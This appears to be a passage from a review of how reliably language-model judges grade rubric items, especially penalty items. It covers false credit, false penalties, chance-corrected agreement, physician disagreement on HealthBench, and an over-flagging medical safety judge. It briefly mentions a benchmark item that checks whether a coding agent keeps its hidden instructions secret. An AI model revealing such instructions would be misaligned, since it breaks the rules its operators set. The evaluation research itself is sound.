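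Chen and colleagues use a rule-based check, rather than the GAPS judges, to detect irrelevant sentences. The check compares each sentence with the required items, using similarity of meaning and shared keywords, and applies a small penalty to sentences that match none. (Elsewhere the paper says that a language model makes the comparison, so the check may not be purely rule-based.) This should make the verdicts more consistent, but it treats anything the rubric's author left out as irrelevant. In the cold answer, "Rest, drink plenty of fluids" matches neither required item, so the check could penalize good advice. Ryu and colleagues' definition of necessity has the same weakness. GAPS has about 12 required items per question, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

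### Overstated claims

One of Dai and colleagues' tasks is to write a discharge summary for a patient with confirmed COVID-19 and irritated, watery eyes. The records contain no eye examination, but another team noted "COVID conjunctivitis". A summary that repeats this as an established diagnosis overstates the evidence. The judge can detect this by comparing the summary with the facts in the task.

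Another task is about lecanemab, a drug for early Alzheimer's disease. Slower decline in a trial does not mean that patients improved, so an answer that says patients will improve overstates the result. Detecting this requires knowledge of what the trial measured, unless the rubric explains it. The first kind of overstatement should be easier to detect. In Kim and colleagues' reversed-scale experiments, most judges were likewise steadiest when checking a summary against its source.

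Even a judge that has the relevant evidence must assess how strong a claim that evidence supports. "May", "probably" and "does" express different degrees of certainty, and experts can disagree about which one a study justifies. Too much hedging is also a fault, since it can leave the user with no usable advice.

There is little direct data on overstatement. In the closest study, Rao and Callison-Burch had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash apply the same 931 required items to reports from three AI research systems. The judges disagreed on 600 of the 2,793 pairs of verdicts, or 21.5%. They disagreed on 27.9% for items about critical analysis, such as assessing a method's strengths and limitations, and 21.5% for items that require the report to mention something. Deciding whether a claim is overstated is more like critical analysis than like spotting a mention, so I expect the higher rate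 of disagreement for overstatement penalties.

That inference is tentative, because these figures compare the judges with each other, and both could be wrong when they agree. The categories are based on keywords, and they overlap. In three-quarters of the disagreements, Gemini's verdict was "met" and Claude's was "not met", so a general difference in strictness accounts for much of the disagreement. The judges can also disagree on items that sound objective. Items with quantitative thresholds had the highest disagreement rate, 36.7%, though that category had only 30 pairs of verdicts.

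In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), language-model judges also agreed with human experts less often on a more subjective question. They matched the experts' majority view 78–84% of the time on whether the work addressed its requirements, and 50–66% of the time on whether its execution was clear.

### Omissions worded as faults

A judge needs no medical knowledge to apply the criterion "Does not mention when to see a doctor." For most penalty items, the judge can quote the passage that contains the fault, but this fault is an omission, so the judge can only quote a passage to show that the penalty doesn't apply. The judge must also decide how much counts as a mention, and "See someone if it gets worse" might or might not be enough.

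Omissions are harder to detect when no rubric item tells the judge what content to look for. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) found that judges scored 0.50–0.63 at telling clinical notes with omissions from complete ones, compared with 0.79–0.94 for added or altered content, where 0.5 is chance.

### Required items can be just as hard

Judges also give credit for required content that is missing. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) describes a patient with a stent who asks how often to have follow-up visits and whether that depends on the country or region. One rubric item gives credit for asking where the patient lives. The answer mentions that guidelines differ between regions but doesn't include this question, and the judge awards the points anyway.

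To measure this kind of false credit, Fan and Yoon had GPT-5.5 edit 1,000 answers that had earned credit during training, each in two ways. One edit removed everything that satisfied a particular item but kept the general statements around it. The other, a control, removed general statements and kept the required content. The judges then graded the edited answers. The table shows how many of the original awards they kept.

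| Judge | Required content removed | General statements removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

A perfect judge would keep none of its awards when the required content was removed (first column) and all of them when general statements were removed (second column). Removing the required content reduced GPT-4o-mini's awards by only 11 percentage points more than removing general statements did, and GPT-5.4-mini's by 25 points more. If GPT-5.5 left traces of the required content behind, some of the retained awards were legitimate, but it would have had to do so very often to explain figures this high.

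The judges in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* were much stricter. When human experts said an answer didn't satisfy an item, the three judges agreed 89–98% of the time, so they gave false credit in 2–11% of these cases. The paper concludes that its judges were stricter than the experts overall, probably because they were less lenient about partly satisfied items.

The two studies used different judges and tasks, and the deletion test was also harder. It removed the required content from answers but left them on the right subject, so a judge that responds to the topic would keep awarding points. Such a judge would also wrongly penalize an answer that mentions antibiotics only to advise against them. If judges do this, their accuracy may depend more on how closely text that doesn't meet a criterion resembles text that does than on whether the criterion adds or deducts points.

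Required items can also depend on knowledge the judge lacks. In one of Dai and colleagues' medical tasks, the rubric required named studies with sample sizes and relapse rates, although no such studies existed. An answer that invented them scored 0.69, and one that said there were none scored 0.14. A penalty for fabricated studies would fix this only if the judge could look the studies up.

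## What agreement figures hide: rare faults and the direction of errors

Most answers have few of the faults that their rubrics list, so "not met" is usually the right verdict on a penalty item. A judge can therefore agree with experts on nearly all penalty items even if most of the penalties it gives are wrong.

### A worked example

Suppose a judge gives 2,000 verdicts on penalty items, and the answer has the fault in 100 of them. If the judge's sensitivity is 80% and its specificity is 95%, it catches 80 of the faults and wrongly penalizes 95 of the 1,900 fault-free cases.

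| | Judge penalizes | Judge doesn't penalize | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault present | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Fault absent | 95 | 1,805 | 1,900 |
| Total | 175 | 1,825 | 2,000 |

The judge is right in 1,885 cases, an accuracy of 94.25%. But only 80 of its 175 penalties are correct, a precision of 46%. A judge that never penalized anything would be right in 1,900 cases, an accuracy of 95%.

Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, does not reward a judge for never penalizing. Such a judge gets 50%, compared with 87.5% here.

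Cohen's kappa takes a different approach and discounts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, 0.9425, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. The judge penalizes 8.75% of cases, and 5% of cases have the fault. If penalties were unrelated to faults, the judge would correctly penalize 0.4% of cases and correctly pass 86.7%, so $p_e$ is 0.871 and kappa is 0.55. A judge that never penalizes gets a kappa of 0.

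Macro F1 is 0.78, the average of 0.58 for "met" and 0.97 for "not met". The high score for "not met", the easy verdict, raises the average and hides much of the weakness on "met".

The next table keeps the same judge and changes only how common the fault is.

| Real faults in 2,000 cases | Accuracy | Accuracy of never penalizing | Precision | Kappa | Macro F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
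| 1,000 | 87.5% | 50% | 94% | 0.75 | 0.87 | 87.5% |
| 100 | 94.25% | 95% | 46% | 0.55 | 0.78 | 87.5% |
| 20 | 94.85% | 99% | 14% | 0.22 | 0.61 | 87.5% |

As the fault gets rarer, accuracy rises and precision falls sharply. Precision can be this low in practice, and for one clinical safety judge it was 15%. Balanced accuracy stays the same, which makes it useful for comparing judges across datasets but also means it can't be used to tell how many penalties are wrong in any one dataset.

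Pooling penalties with required items hides even more. Suppose the judge also gives 18,000 verdicts on required items and gets 85% of them right. Its accuracy on all 20,000 verdicts is then 85.9%, and would rise to 86.0% if the judge stopped giving penalties.

### When chance-corrected agreement collapses

Two graders who rarely penalize will agree most of the time by chance, which leaves little room for agreement above chance. A few disagreements can then bring kappa down to zero.

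This happened in a dataset of student writing from a university computer science course, which Zyska, Rozovskaya and colleagues (2026) present in *Exposía*. Students wrote research proposals and reviewed each other's drafts, and two instructors independently graded each of 110 reviews. Five of the 24 criteria are true penalty items, scored 0 or −1. The table shows how often the two instructors agreed. Krippendorff's alpha is another chance-corrected measure, read much like kappa.

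| What the item penalizes in a review | Share penalized | Raw agreement | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlooks important details | 16% | 0.86 | 0.40 |
| Criticizes without saying what is missing | 7% | 0.91 | 0.12 |
| Suggests work beyond the task's scope | 4% | 0.93 | −0.03 |
| Suggests other methods without justification | 2% | 0.96 | −0.01 |
| Contradicts itself | 2% | 0.98 | 0.00 |

Raw agreement rises down the table while alpha falls to zero. With so few penalties, a single case can change the coefficient greatly. For example, two instructors might grade the same 110 reviews and each penalize two. If they choose different reviews, they agree on 106 and kappa is −0.02. If they have one review in common, they agree on 108 and kappa is 0.49. If they choose the same two, kappa is 1.

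Zyska and colleagues conclude that alpha is misleading for such items and rely mainly on raw agreement. Alpha is indeed unstable here, but raw agreement is also misleading, because nearly all of it comes from reviews that neither instructor penalized. The negative alpha for out-of-scope suggestions means that the instructors hardly ever penalized the same review. When instructors regraded 60 of the reviews, alpha was 0.22 for overlooked details and between −0.04 and 0 for the other four items. So even people seem to find these penalties hard to reproduce. Counts of the penalties each grader gave and of those they shared would be more informative than either measure.

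The dataset also includes judgments by GPT-5.2, whose agreement with an instructor on these five items averaged 0.85. Instructors gave the penalty in only about 6% of cases, so a judge that never penalized would have scored about 0.94. Missed faults can account for at most about 6 of the 15 percentage points of disagreement. The rest must be penalties that GPT-5.2 gave and the instructor didn't. In the following year's course, GPT-5.2 scored 0.91, and a judge that never penalized would have scored about 0.96.

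Some of those extra penalties may be fair. The first year's instructors had been told to resolve doubts in the student's favor, and GPT-5.2 saw the review but not the proposal it discussed. Even so, an agreement of 0.85 is less impressive when compared with the score a judge would get by never applying a penalty.

### Yes-saying and leniency

A judge that gives false credit may tend to mark items "met" regardless of what they describe, or it may tend to choose whichever verdict gives the answer more points. Both tendencies lead to "met" on required items, but on penalty items the first leads to "met" and the second to "not met".

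| Tendency | Required item | Penalty item | Absence-based item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-saying (returns "met" too easily) | False credit | False penalty | Overlooks the fault |
| Leniency (favors the answer) | False credit | Missed fault | Overlooks the fault |

The chatbot's answer about the cold never asks about long-term illness, but an extreme yes-sayer and an extremely lenient judge both award the three points for asking. The yes-sayer also deducts four points for recommending antibiotics, whether or not the answer does so, which makes the normalized reward 8/12. The lenient judge never deducts anything, so the reward is 12/12 even if the answer recommends antibiotics.

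Absence-based items don't distinguish these judges, because "met" is both the affirmative verdict and the favorable one. Mahmoud and colleagues' test had no penalty items, so Qwen3-30B-A3B's many wrong "met" verdicts there could come from a tendency toward either affirmative or favorable verdicts.

On items that award credit, a judge that marks criteria "met" too rarely and a judge that grades too harshly both deny credit for content that is there. On penalty items, the first judge misses faults, while the second penalizes faults that aren't there.

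Penalty items are therefore the test, but interpreting the results requires looking at the same judge's errors on required items. False penalties suggest yes-saying if the judge also gives false credit, and harshness if it also misses required content. A judge can also be both lenient and prone to yes-saying, and the two tendencies would partly cancel out on penalty items. Missed faults don't prove leniency, since a judge that doesn't know enough to recognize a fault will also return "not met".

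The wording test suggested earlier would also distinguish yes-saying from leniency. A yes-saying judge would tend to return "met" for both "Recommends antibiotics" and "Does not recommend antibiotics", while a lenient judge would return "met" for only one of them.

The evidence from true penalty items so far suggests that judges are not lenient. On MA-Bench's negative items, the judge gave 13 false penalties and missed one fault, although confusing wording may explain some of these errors. GPT-5.2 also made extra deductions from the student reviews. Either yes-saying or harshness could explain both results.

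### Feedback on 366 student programs

The best-known evidence that judges are too agreeable comes from a task without penalty items. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 language models write feedback on 366 incorrect Python programs by high-school students, then had the same models judge all the feedback. Human experts labeled the output of six of the models and found about 7.5% of it invalid because it made a wrong suggestion or referred to code that didn't exist.

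Most of the judges recognized over 96% of the valid feedback but under 25% of the invalid feedback. The exception, Gemini 2.5 Pro, recognized the largest share of the invalid feedback (53.5%) but the smallest share of the valid feedback (83.8%). About a quarter of the invalid items were missed by all 14 judges.

Overall accuracy hides this failure because only 7.5% of the items in this data are invalid. A judge that recognizes 96% of valid items and 25% of invalid ones is right about 91% of the time, and a judge that calls every item valid is right 92.5% of the time.

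Jain and colleagues call the pattern "agreeableness bias", but the study can't tell yes-saying from leniency. The prompt asked the judge to classify each piece of feedback as "valid" or "invalid", and "valid" is both the affirmative answer and the kind one. If the cause is leniency, the same judges would miss faults on penalty items. If it is yes-saying, they would give false penalties. The cause could also be simple difficulty, since spotting a bad suggestion means working out what the student's program does. (All 14 judges date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may well be better at this.)

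The team tried two ways to correct the bias when estimating what share of each model's feedback was valid. With a single judge, the largest error in these estimates was 17.6 percentage points. A majority vote of the 14 judges reduced it to 4.8 points, after the team had repaired many missing or malformed verdicts.

A minority veto, which rejects a piece of feedback if at least 4 of the 14 judges call it invalid, did better. Its worst error was 2.8 points. It correctly identified 95.5% of valid feedback and 30.9% of invalid feedback, while the majority vote identified 19.2% of invalid feedback.

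Even the veto missed more than two-thirds of the invalid feedback. Its estimates were close because its errors offset each other. Out of 1,000 pieces of feedback, about 75 are invalid. At these rates, the veto rejects about 23 of those and wrongly rejects about 42 valid ones. The total of 65 is close to the true 75, although most of the rejections are wrong.

The threshold of four votes also came from the human-labeled data, so it may not suit another task. A similar rule for penalties, which deducted points if 4 of 14 judges reported a fault, would catch more faults but also add more false penalties. That would make it a poor choice for the judge in the worked example, whose main problem is false penalties.

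The other correction is a regression. If a share $g$ of a model's feedback is valid, and a judge recognizes a share $a$ of valid feedback and a share $b$ of invalid feedback, then the share it labels valid should be

$$P = g\,a + (1-g)(1-b)$$

The 14 judges and 14 feedback-writing models give 196 observed values of $P$. From these, the regression estimates 42 unknowns (14 values of $g$, and an $a$ and a $b$ for each judge), using human labels to anchor them. Without human labels, its worst error averaged 15.8 points. With labels for five models, its error on the sixth averaged 1.2 points. Jain and colleagues describe this as twice as good as the veto, but the comparison isn't quite fair, because 1.2 points is an average and the veto's 2.8 points is its worst result across all six models.

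The method also assumes that a judge is equally good at assessing every model's feedback. If one model's mistakes are unusually subtle, the regression will overestimate that model.

### Two benchmarks of individual rubric verdicts

Two newer benchmarks test judges on rubric items directly. Neither has penalty items, and only one separates prohibitions from requirements.

*RUBRICEVAL* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether judges can tell if a response follows an instruction. Its 3,486 items come from existing benchmarks, where people wrote or checked them, and the responses come from nine open-weight models.

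Models supplied most of the labels. Four judges first graded each full checklist, and the team discarded every item on which they all agreed. The judges then looked at the disputed items one at a time, and the items they now agreed on became the Easy set (2,034 items). For the rest, two more models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, read the judges' reasoning. The items these two agreed on became the Hard set (1,452 items), and the team discarded the others. Two people checked a sample of 160 labels and agreed with 85% of them (kappa 0.70).

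The table gives balanced accuracy on the Hard set for five of the 12 judges tested. "Compositional" instructions contain conditions or chained steps, and "system" instructions set rules for a whole conversation.

| Judge | Constrained | Compositional | Multi-turn | System | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 87.4 | 81.0 | 88.5 | 82.4 | 84.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.6 | 83.9 | 87.8 | 78.9 | 83.0 |
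| gpt-oss-120b | 80.0 | 61.8 | 82.3 | 79.4 | 75.9 |
| GPT-4o | 48.5 | 68.0 | 57.9 | 49.5 | 56.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58.7 | 52.0 | 59.8 | 52.1 | 55.7 |

GPT-4o's score fell from 84.4 on the Easy set to 56.0 on the Hard set, which is near chance. But the way the team built the Hard set affects the ranking. The top judge, o3, helped decide the labels. The set contains only items on which the four original judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, disagreed, so it is bound to include many of their mistakes.

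Pan and colleagues also compare items that require certain content with items that forbid it:

| Judge | Content inclusion | Content exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 86.8% | 87.8% |
| o3-mini | 80.6% | 83.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 77.1% | 80.4% |
| GPT-4o | 72.3% | 71.4% |

Three of the four judges did slightly better on exclusions, so these results don't suggest that prohibitions are harder to judge. However, the exclusions check that something is absent. One asks whether a text avoids the letter "e", and "yes" is the good answer. The figures also measure only overall accuracy, so if most responses obeyed the prohibitions, a judge could score well while missing many of the violations. The paper doesn't report what share of violations each judge caught.

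RuVerBench, from *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026), has much stronger labels. It contains 1,615 items about long research reports and 843 about coding agents' work logs, which average 49,400 tokens. Two groups of people independently labeled every item. They agreed on 90.4% of items (kappa 0.81), and the team settled the disagreements by rechecking the evidence.

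The table shows balanced accuracy for four of the 18 judges. The overall scores are averages of the category scores.

| Category | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.7 | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Research reports, overall** | 94.7 | 91.4 | 91.7 | 85.6 |
| Format | 95.6 | 95.1 | 93.6 | 91.9 |
| Numbers | 93.8 | 93.3 | 91.9 | 85.9 |
| Logic | 95.7 | 86.4 | 91.2 | 82.1 |
| Facts | 93.8 | 91.0 | 90.3 | 82.3 |
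| **Coding logs, overall** | 86.5 | 89.4 | 85.0 | 72.3 |
| Task | 84.7 | 86.4 | 86.5 | 80.0 |
| Planning | 83.7 | 92.6 | 82.7 | 80.1 |
| Tools | 90.3 | 89.7 | 81.8 | 59.2 |
| Rules | 87.3 | 88.9 | 89.0 | 69.8 |

The best judges are about as accurate as the human annotators, who averaged 94.5 on research reports and 90.5 on coding logs when compared with the final labels. The coding scores by category are less precise than they look. Only 145 of the 843 coding items are labeled "not satisfied", an average of 36 per category, so one extra mistake on such an item typically lowers that category's score by more than a point.

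None of the eight categories isolates prohibitions. "Rules" comes closest, but it mixes safety rules with project requirements and communication style. In one example of a prohibition, an item checks whether a coding agent avoids revealing its hidden instructions. A user asks for a secret key, and the agent refuses but mentions the hidden rule against sharing it. The judge wrongly marks the item as satisfied because the agent protected the key, which the item wasn't about.

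The labeling guidelines may also be hard to apply to prohibitions. Under them, annotators need positive evidence to mark an item as satisfied, and the lack of a visible violation isn't enough. If an item prohibits an agent from mentioning its instructions and the agent never does, the annotator has no passage to cite.

Peng and colleagues found that a judge's strictness depends on the task. On coding logs, GPT-5.4 was strict and often treated optional steps as mandatory, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes overlooked missing steps. On research reports, GPT-5.4 and Gemini were permissive and Claude was strict. A judge's strictness on one kind of material is therefore weak evidence of its strictness on another. It is again unclear whether "permissive" here means yes-saying or leniency.

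A judge with a high score on these benchmarks could still give many false penalties. Suppose its sensitivity and specificity on penalty items were both 94.7%, matching the best score in the table. If 5% of cases had the fault, 48% of its penalties would be correct. If both rates were 89.4%, the best score on coding logs, 31% would be correct.

### Correcting a penalty rate

A developer who knows a judge's sensitivity and specificity can estimate how common a fault really is, even if many of the judge's penalties are wrong. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. It solves the same equation as the regression, but for one judge whose error rates are already known. If $p$ is the share of cases that the judge penalizes, the estimated share with the fault is

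$$\hat\theta = \frac{p + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

In the worked example, the judge penalizes 175 of 2,000 cases, so $p$ is 0.0875. The estimate is (0.0875 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.0375 / 0.75 = 0.05, or 100 cases, which is the correct number.

The uncorrected rate can be too high or too low. Lee and colleagues show that the two kinds of error cancel out when the true rate equals

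$$\frac{1-\text{specificity}}{2-\text{sensitivity}-\text{specificity}}$$

The break-even point for the judge in the example is 20%. It overstates how common a fault is when the true rate is below that, and understates it when the true rate is above. A typical judge in the study of student programs, with 25% sensitivity to invalid feedback and 96% specificity, has a break-even point of about 5%. The true rate was 7.5%, so it reported too few faults.

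Sensitivity and specificity usually have to be estimated from a human-labeled sample, and when faults are rare, a small error in specificity can greatly change the estimated fault rate. If the developer in the example believed that specificity was 97% instead of 95%, the estimated fault rate would be 7.5% instead of 5%. At 93%, it would be 2.4%.

Lee and colleagues also give a formula for the uncertainty, which shows where more human labels would help. With labels for 100 cases that have the fault and 100 that don't, the 95% margin of error in the example is roughly ±5.7 percentage points, too wide to be useful for a 5% rate. Labeling 1,000 fault-free cases instead of 100 reduces it to about ±2.4 points. Labeling more real faults would barely help, because sensitivity has little effect on the estimate when so few cases have the fault. (It would still help a developer who wants to know how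 many faults the judge misses.)

The judge's sensitivity and specificity must be the same on the labeled sample as on the benchmark, though the share of faults can differ. A sample of short answers may therefore be unsuitable for correcting results on long ones. Sensitivity and specificity must also add up to more than 1. For the typical judge of student programs, they add up to only 1.21, so the formula divides by 0.21, which multiplies any error in the observed rate by almost five.

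The formula corrects the total but not the individual verdicts. In the example, it recovers the true count of 100 faults but doesn't identify which 95 of the 175 penalties are false or which 20 faulty answers the judge missed. A corrected total may be enough for a benchmark that reports how often a model gives unsafe advice, but it doesn't help with training, where each answer's reward depends on its own verdicts.

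## How judges compare with physicians

Calculating a judge's sensitivity or precision requires correct verdicts to compare with the judge's. For medical answers, a group of physicians usually supplies them, but physicians often disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion.

### How often physicians agree

OpenAI has released the physician verdicts that it used to check HealthBench's grader. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzes 60,896 of these verdicts, which 186 physicians gave on 34 criteria. A case is one answer checked against one criterion, and exactly two physicians judged 94% of cases. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases.

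Physicians agreed with each other somewhat more often than they would by chance. They answered "met" 77% of the time, so two physicians answering at random at that rate would disagree on about 35% of cases (2 × 0.77 × 0.23). They actually disagreed on 22.5%, which gives a kappa of roughly 0.36.

Disagreement was highest, at 30.0%, on criteria about context seeking, such as whether the answer asks for missing information. It was 25.8% for emergency referrals and lowest, at 19.2%, for hedging. This last figure is a little surprising, since one might expect experts to differ over how much certainty the evidence justifies. But these criteria reward handling uncertainty well, and physicians might agree less about penalties for overstatement.

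Borgohain and Mariathas tested many possible explanations for the disagreement, and most explained very little:

| Possible explanation | Result |
|---|---|
| Some physicians are stricter | 2.4% of the variation in verdicts |
| Some criteria are more contentious | 3.6–6.9% of the variation in disagreement |
| Medical specialty of the question | No reliable difference between any two of 26 specialties |
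| Evaluative wording in the criterion | About 1% of the variation in disagreement |
| Real medical uncertainty | 13.4% disagreement, against 13.2% with no uncertainty |
| Missing context or ambiguous phrasing | 28.0% disagreement, against 13.2% with no uncertainty |

Of these, only missing context made a large difference to the disagreement rate. In the cold example, physicians would be more likely to disagree if the user hadn't said how long the fever had lasted than if medicine had no settled answer. But even missing context explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Physicians also tended to agree on clearly good and clearly bad answers and to disagree on borderline ones, although this partly results from how the analysis measures quality.

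Most of the variation is specific to combinations of answer, criterion and physician. Some of it may be inconsistency, but no physician graded the same case twice, so how much can't be measured.

### HealthBench's physician verdicts include no penalties

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), which tested judges on the same 34 criteria, reports that all of them have positive weights, so none is a penalty. HealthBench's full rubrics do contain penalties, but the released verdicts cover only a small set of "consensus" criteria that physicians validated. Neither paper could therefore use these data to compare agreement on positive and negative criteria.

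HealthBench's best-known result about its grader is that GPT-4.1 had a macro F1 of 0.709 against physicians, while physicians scored between 0.57 and 0.73 against each other, depending on the theme. This is good evidence that GPT-4.1 agrees with physicians about as well as they agree among themselves on items that award credit, but it doesn't directly measure agreement on penalties.

At least one of the 34 is an absence-based item, which an answer meets if it contains no inaccuracies that could lead to harm. Rao and Callison-Burch added a fixed instruction that defined "met" to mean that the answer contains the thing described. For one judge, the instruction slightly raised accuracy across HealthBench but lowered it by 30.8 percentage points on this item, probably because "met" here means that something is absent. The loss amounts to about four verdicts, so it is only weak evidence of how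 judges handle faults.

### Accuracy and shared errors on HealthBench

Rao and Callison-Burch compared three language-model judges with two "decision models", Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no explanation. The HealthBench part of the test had 406 verdicts on 200 chatbot replies, with the physicians' majority verdict taken as correct.

| Judge | Accuracy | False credit (share of unmet items) | Missed content (share of met items) |
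|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 79.6% | 22.3% | 18.8% |
| Jev | 77.3% | 31.4% | 15.1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 76.4% | 23.9% | 23.4% |
| Decider | 71.9% | 41.5% | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 70.4% | 17.0% | 40.4% |

(The Decider reached 79.6% without the added instruction.)

Both decision models gave false credit about twice as often as they missed content. Luna did the opposite, missing content 88 times and giving false credit 32 times. Gemini and DeepSeek made the two errors fairly equally. Because every item awards credit, the results can't show whether the Decider's false credit comes from a tendency to answer yes or from leniency.

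Rao and Callison-Burch compared the judges with physicians using a leave-one-out reference. They scored each physician against the majority of the other physicians who graded the same item, then scored the judges against those same majorities. The physicians score 98.1% over all 406 items, but this figure is an artifact of how the sample was chosen. It excludes ties, so whenever only two physicians graded an item, they necessarily agreed.

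Fifty items had three or more physicians. The physician reference on these items is 87.3% (95% interval 79.7% to 93.3%). The language-model judges and Jev scored between 73.0% and 84.1%, depending on the judge and how the question was asked, and the Decider scored between 89.7% and 91.3%. None of the differences from the physicians is statistically clear, which isn't surprising with 50 items from 20 replies.

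The other 356 items are more informative about the judges' mistakes. The two physicians agreed on every one of them, and most of the judges' errors fall there. Disagreement among physicians therefore can't account for most of the 20–30% error rates in the table. (The sample was, however, harder than ordinary HealthBench grading, because it had a much larger share of unmet criteria.)

Different judges also tend to make the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch examined 12 of Jev's most confident errors on HealthBench, six in each direction. The three language-model judges repeated Jev's wrong answer in 32 of 36 verdicts, compared with about 10 expected if errors were independent. The physicians had been unanimous on 11 of the 12 items. Across all 92 of Jev's errors, the repeat rate was 55.8%, about twice the 27.5% expected.

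For the Decider, the judges repeated 16 of 36 errors, compared with 8.9 expected, and 13 of those 16 were false credit. A second judge's agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, at least on required items. A majority vote of the three language-model judges scored 2.2 points below Gemini alone.

### A safety judge that flags too many answers

*Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (Afrasyab, 2026) comes closest to a physician test of a penalty item. The judge, GPT-5.4-nano, decides whether each answer shows "unsafe overconfidence", which roughly means giving a definite diagnosis or treatment plan without enough information. A flag carries no points, but it serves the same purpose as marking a penalty item "met".

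Three physicians rated a sample of 120 answers without seeing the judge's verdicts. A majority of them called 6.7% of the answers unsafe. The judge flagged 44%, including all the answers the majority called unsafe, so the majority agreed with only 15% of its flags.

Few of these answers were unsafe, so Afrasyab collected a second set of 72 answers, chosen to include more unsafe ones. They came from questions with missing information and prompts that forced the model to commit to an answer, and Afrasyab selected them without using any judge's verdicts. The physicians could assess 66 of them. The table shows the results for both sets, with counts calculated from the paper's percentages where necessary.

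| | First set | Enriched set |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 120 | 66 |
| Unsafe, according to the physician majority | 8 | 6 |
| Flagged by the judge | 53 | 33 |
| Unsafe answers caught | 8 | 6 |
| Safe answers flagged | 45 | 27 |
| Sensitivity | 100% | 100% |
| Specificity | 60% | 55% |
| Precision | 15% | 18% |

On the first set, the judge agreed with the physicians on about 63% of answers, whereas a judge that never flagged anything would have agreed on 93%. Precision is low partly because unsafe answers are rare, but a specificity of 55–60% is poor regardless of how common unsafe answers are.

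The sensitivity figure is much less certain because the enriched set had only six unsafe answers, and its 95% interval runs from 61% to 100%. The result also changes slightly with how the physicians' ratings are counted. If an answer counts as unsafe when any of the three physicians rated it unsafe, the judge caught seven of eight. One physician agreed only moderately with the other two. Without that physician's ratings, the judge caught all seven unsafe answers, with a specificity of 56%.

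Claude Sonnet 5 flagged far fewer answers using the same rubric. The two judges agreed on 67% of the 3,534 answers they both graded (kappa 0.19). GPT-5.4-nano flagged 1,147 answers that Sonnet did not, and Sonnet flagged 15 that GPT-5.4-nano did not. In the enriched set, Sonnet's specificity was 98% on the 44 answers it graded. But the physicians judged only one of those answers unsafe, so Sonnet's sensitivity is unknown.

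Physicians also reviewed a separate set of 90 answers, chosen to include many on which the two judges disagreed. Afrasyab excluded the ratings of one of the three reviewers for this set. That reviewer had called 87.8% of the answers unsafe, compared with 5.8% in the first set, and had given almost identical explanations for 79 of the 90. The other two reviewers agreed with Sonnet that all 46 of the disputed answers they could judge were safe, so the excluded ratings wouldn't have changed the majority.

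The physicians couldn't assess 21 of the 90 answers, mostly because the text was cut off, and both judges had flagged a disproportionate number of these. The review is therefore strong evidence that GPT-5.4-nano raises false alarms, but weak evidence about what Sonnet misses.

### What sets off the false alarms

GPT-5.4-nano seems to react to how definite an answer sounds. Some questions were diagnostic cases with all the information present, and others were similar cases with test results removed. Overconfidence should be more common when results are missing, but under the standard prompt the judge flagged 64.0% of the answers to complete cases and 54.5% of the answers to cases with missing results.

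Part of the problem may be that the paper defines the fault in two ways. In the introduction, an answer has the fault if it gives a definite recommendation without enough information *and* neither states its uncertainty nor asks for what is missing. The description of the scoring joins these conditions with "or", so an answer could have the fault just for not asking for more information. A judge that followed the second version literally would flag many answers that physicians consider safe.

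Afrasyab's main experiment tested a prompt that tells a model to list the evidence it has and the evidence it lacks, and not to give a definite diagnosis if the evidence is insufficient. The share of flagged answers fell from 49.3% to 24.7%. When Sonnet judged the answers, the share fell by 13.1 points, about half as much.

The correction formula that Lee and colleagues recommend for such rates fails here. With the enriched set's sensitivity of 100% and specificity of 55%, it converts the 49.3% into a plausible true rate of about 8%, but the 24.7% into an impossible −37%. Because the judge flags only 24.7% of these cautious answers, its specificity on them must be at least 75%. The judge's false-alarm rate changes with the style of the answer, so no single correction works for both prompts.

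The rate also differs between the models being judged. GPT-5.4-nano flagged Gemini 3.5 Flash's answers 54 percentage points more often than Sonnet did, but for Grok 4.3's answers the gap was only 5 points. A penalty based on GPT-5.4-nano's judgments would therefore lower some models' scores much more than others', for reasons that have little to do with safety.

It could also favor less useful answers. On cases that had enough information for a diagnosis, the cautious prompt reduced correct diagnoses from 80.3% to 50.3%. For Gemini the drop was from 75% to 17%. (Another language model scored these diagnoses, and physicians haven't checked them.)

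### What clinicians made of flagged errors in medical notes

In *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), clinicians agreed with almost every flagged error. The study is a census of errors in 565 clinical notes written by three commercial AI scribes, which listen to a consultation or read a transcript and then draft the note. One model proposed possible errors, and 5,898 of these went to two further reviewers told to refute each one if they reasonably could. A third model settled disagreements. This left 618 findings, and 31.3% of the notes had at least one.

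A physician co-author reviewed 21 of the surviving findings and upheld 20. An independent clinician reviewed 12 others and upheld all of them. These reviews suggest a precision of around 95%, compared with 15% in Afrasyab's first set.

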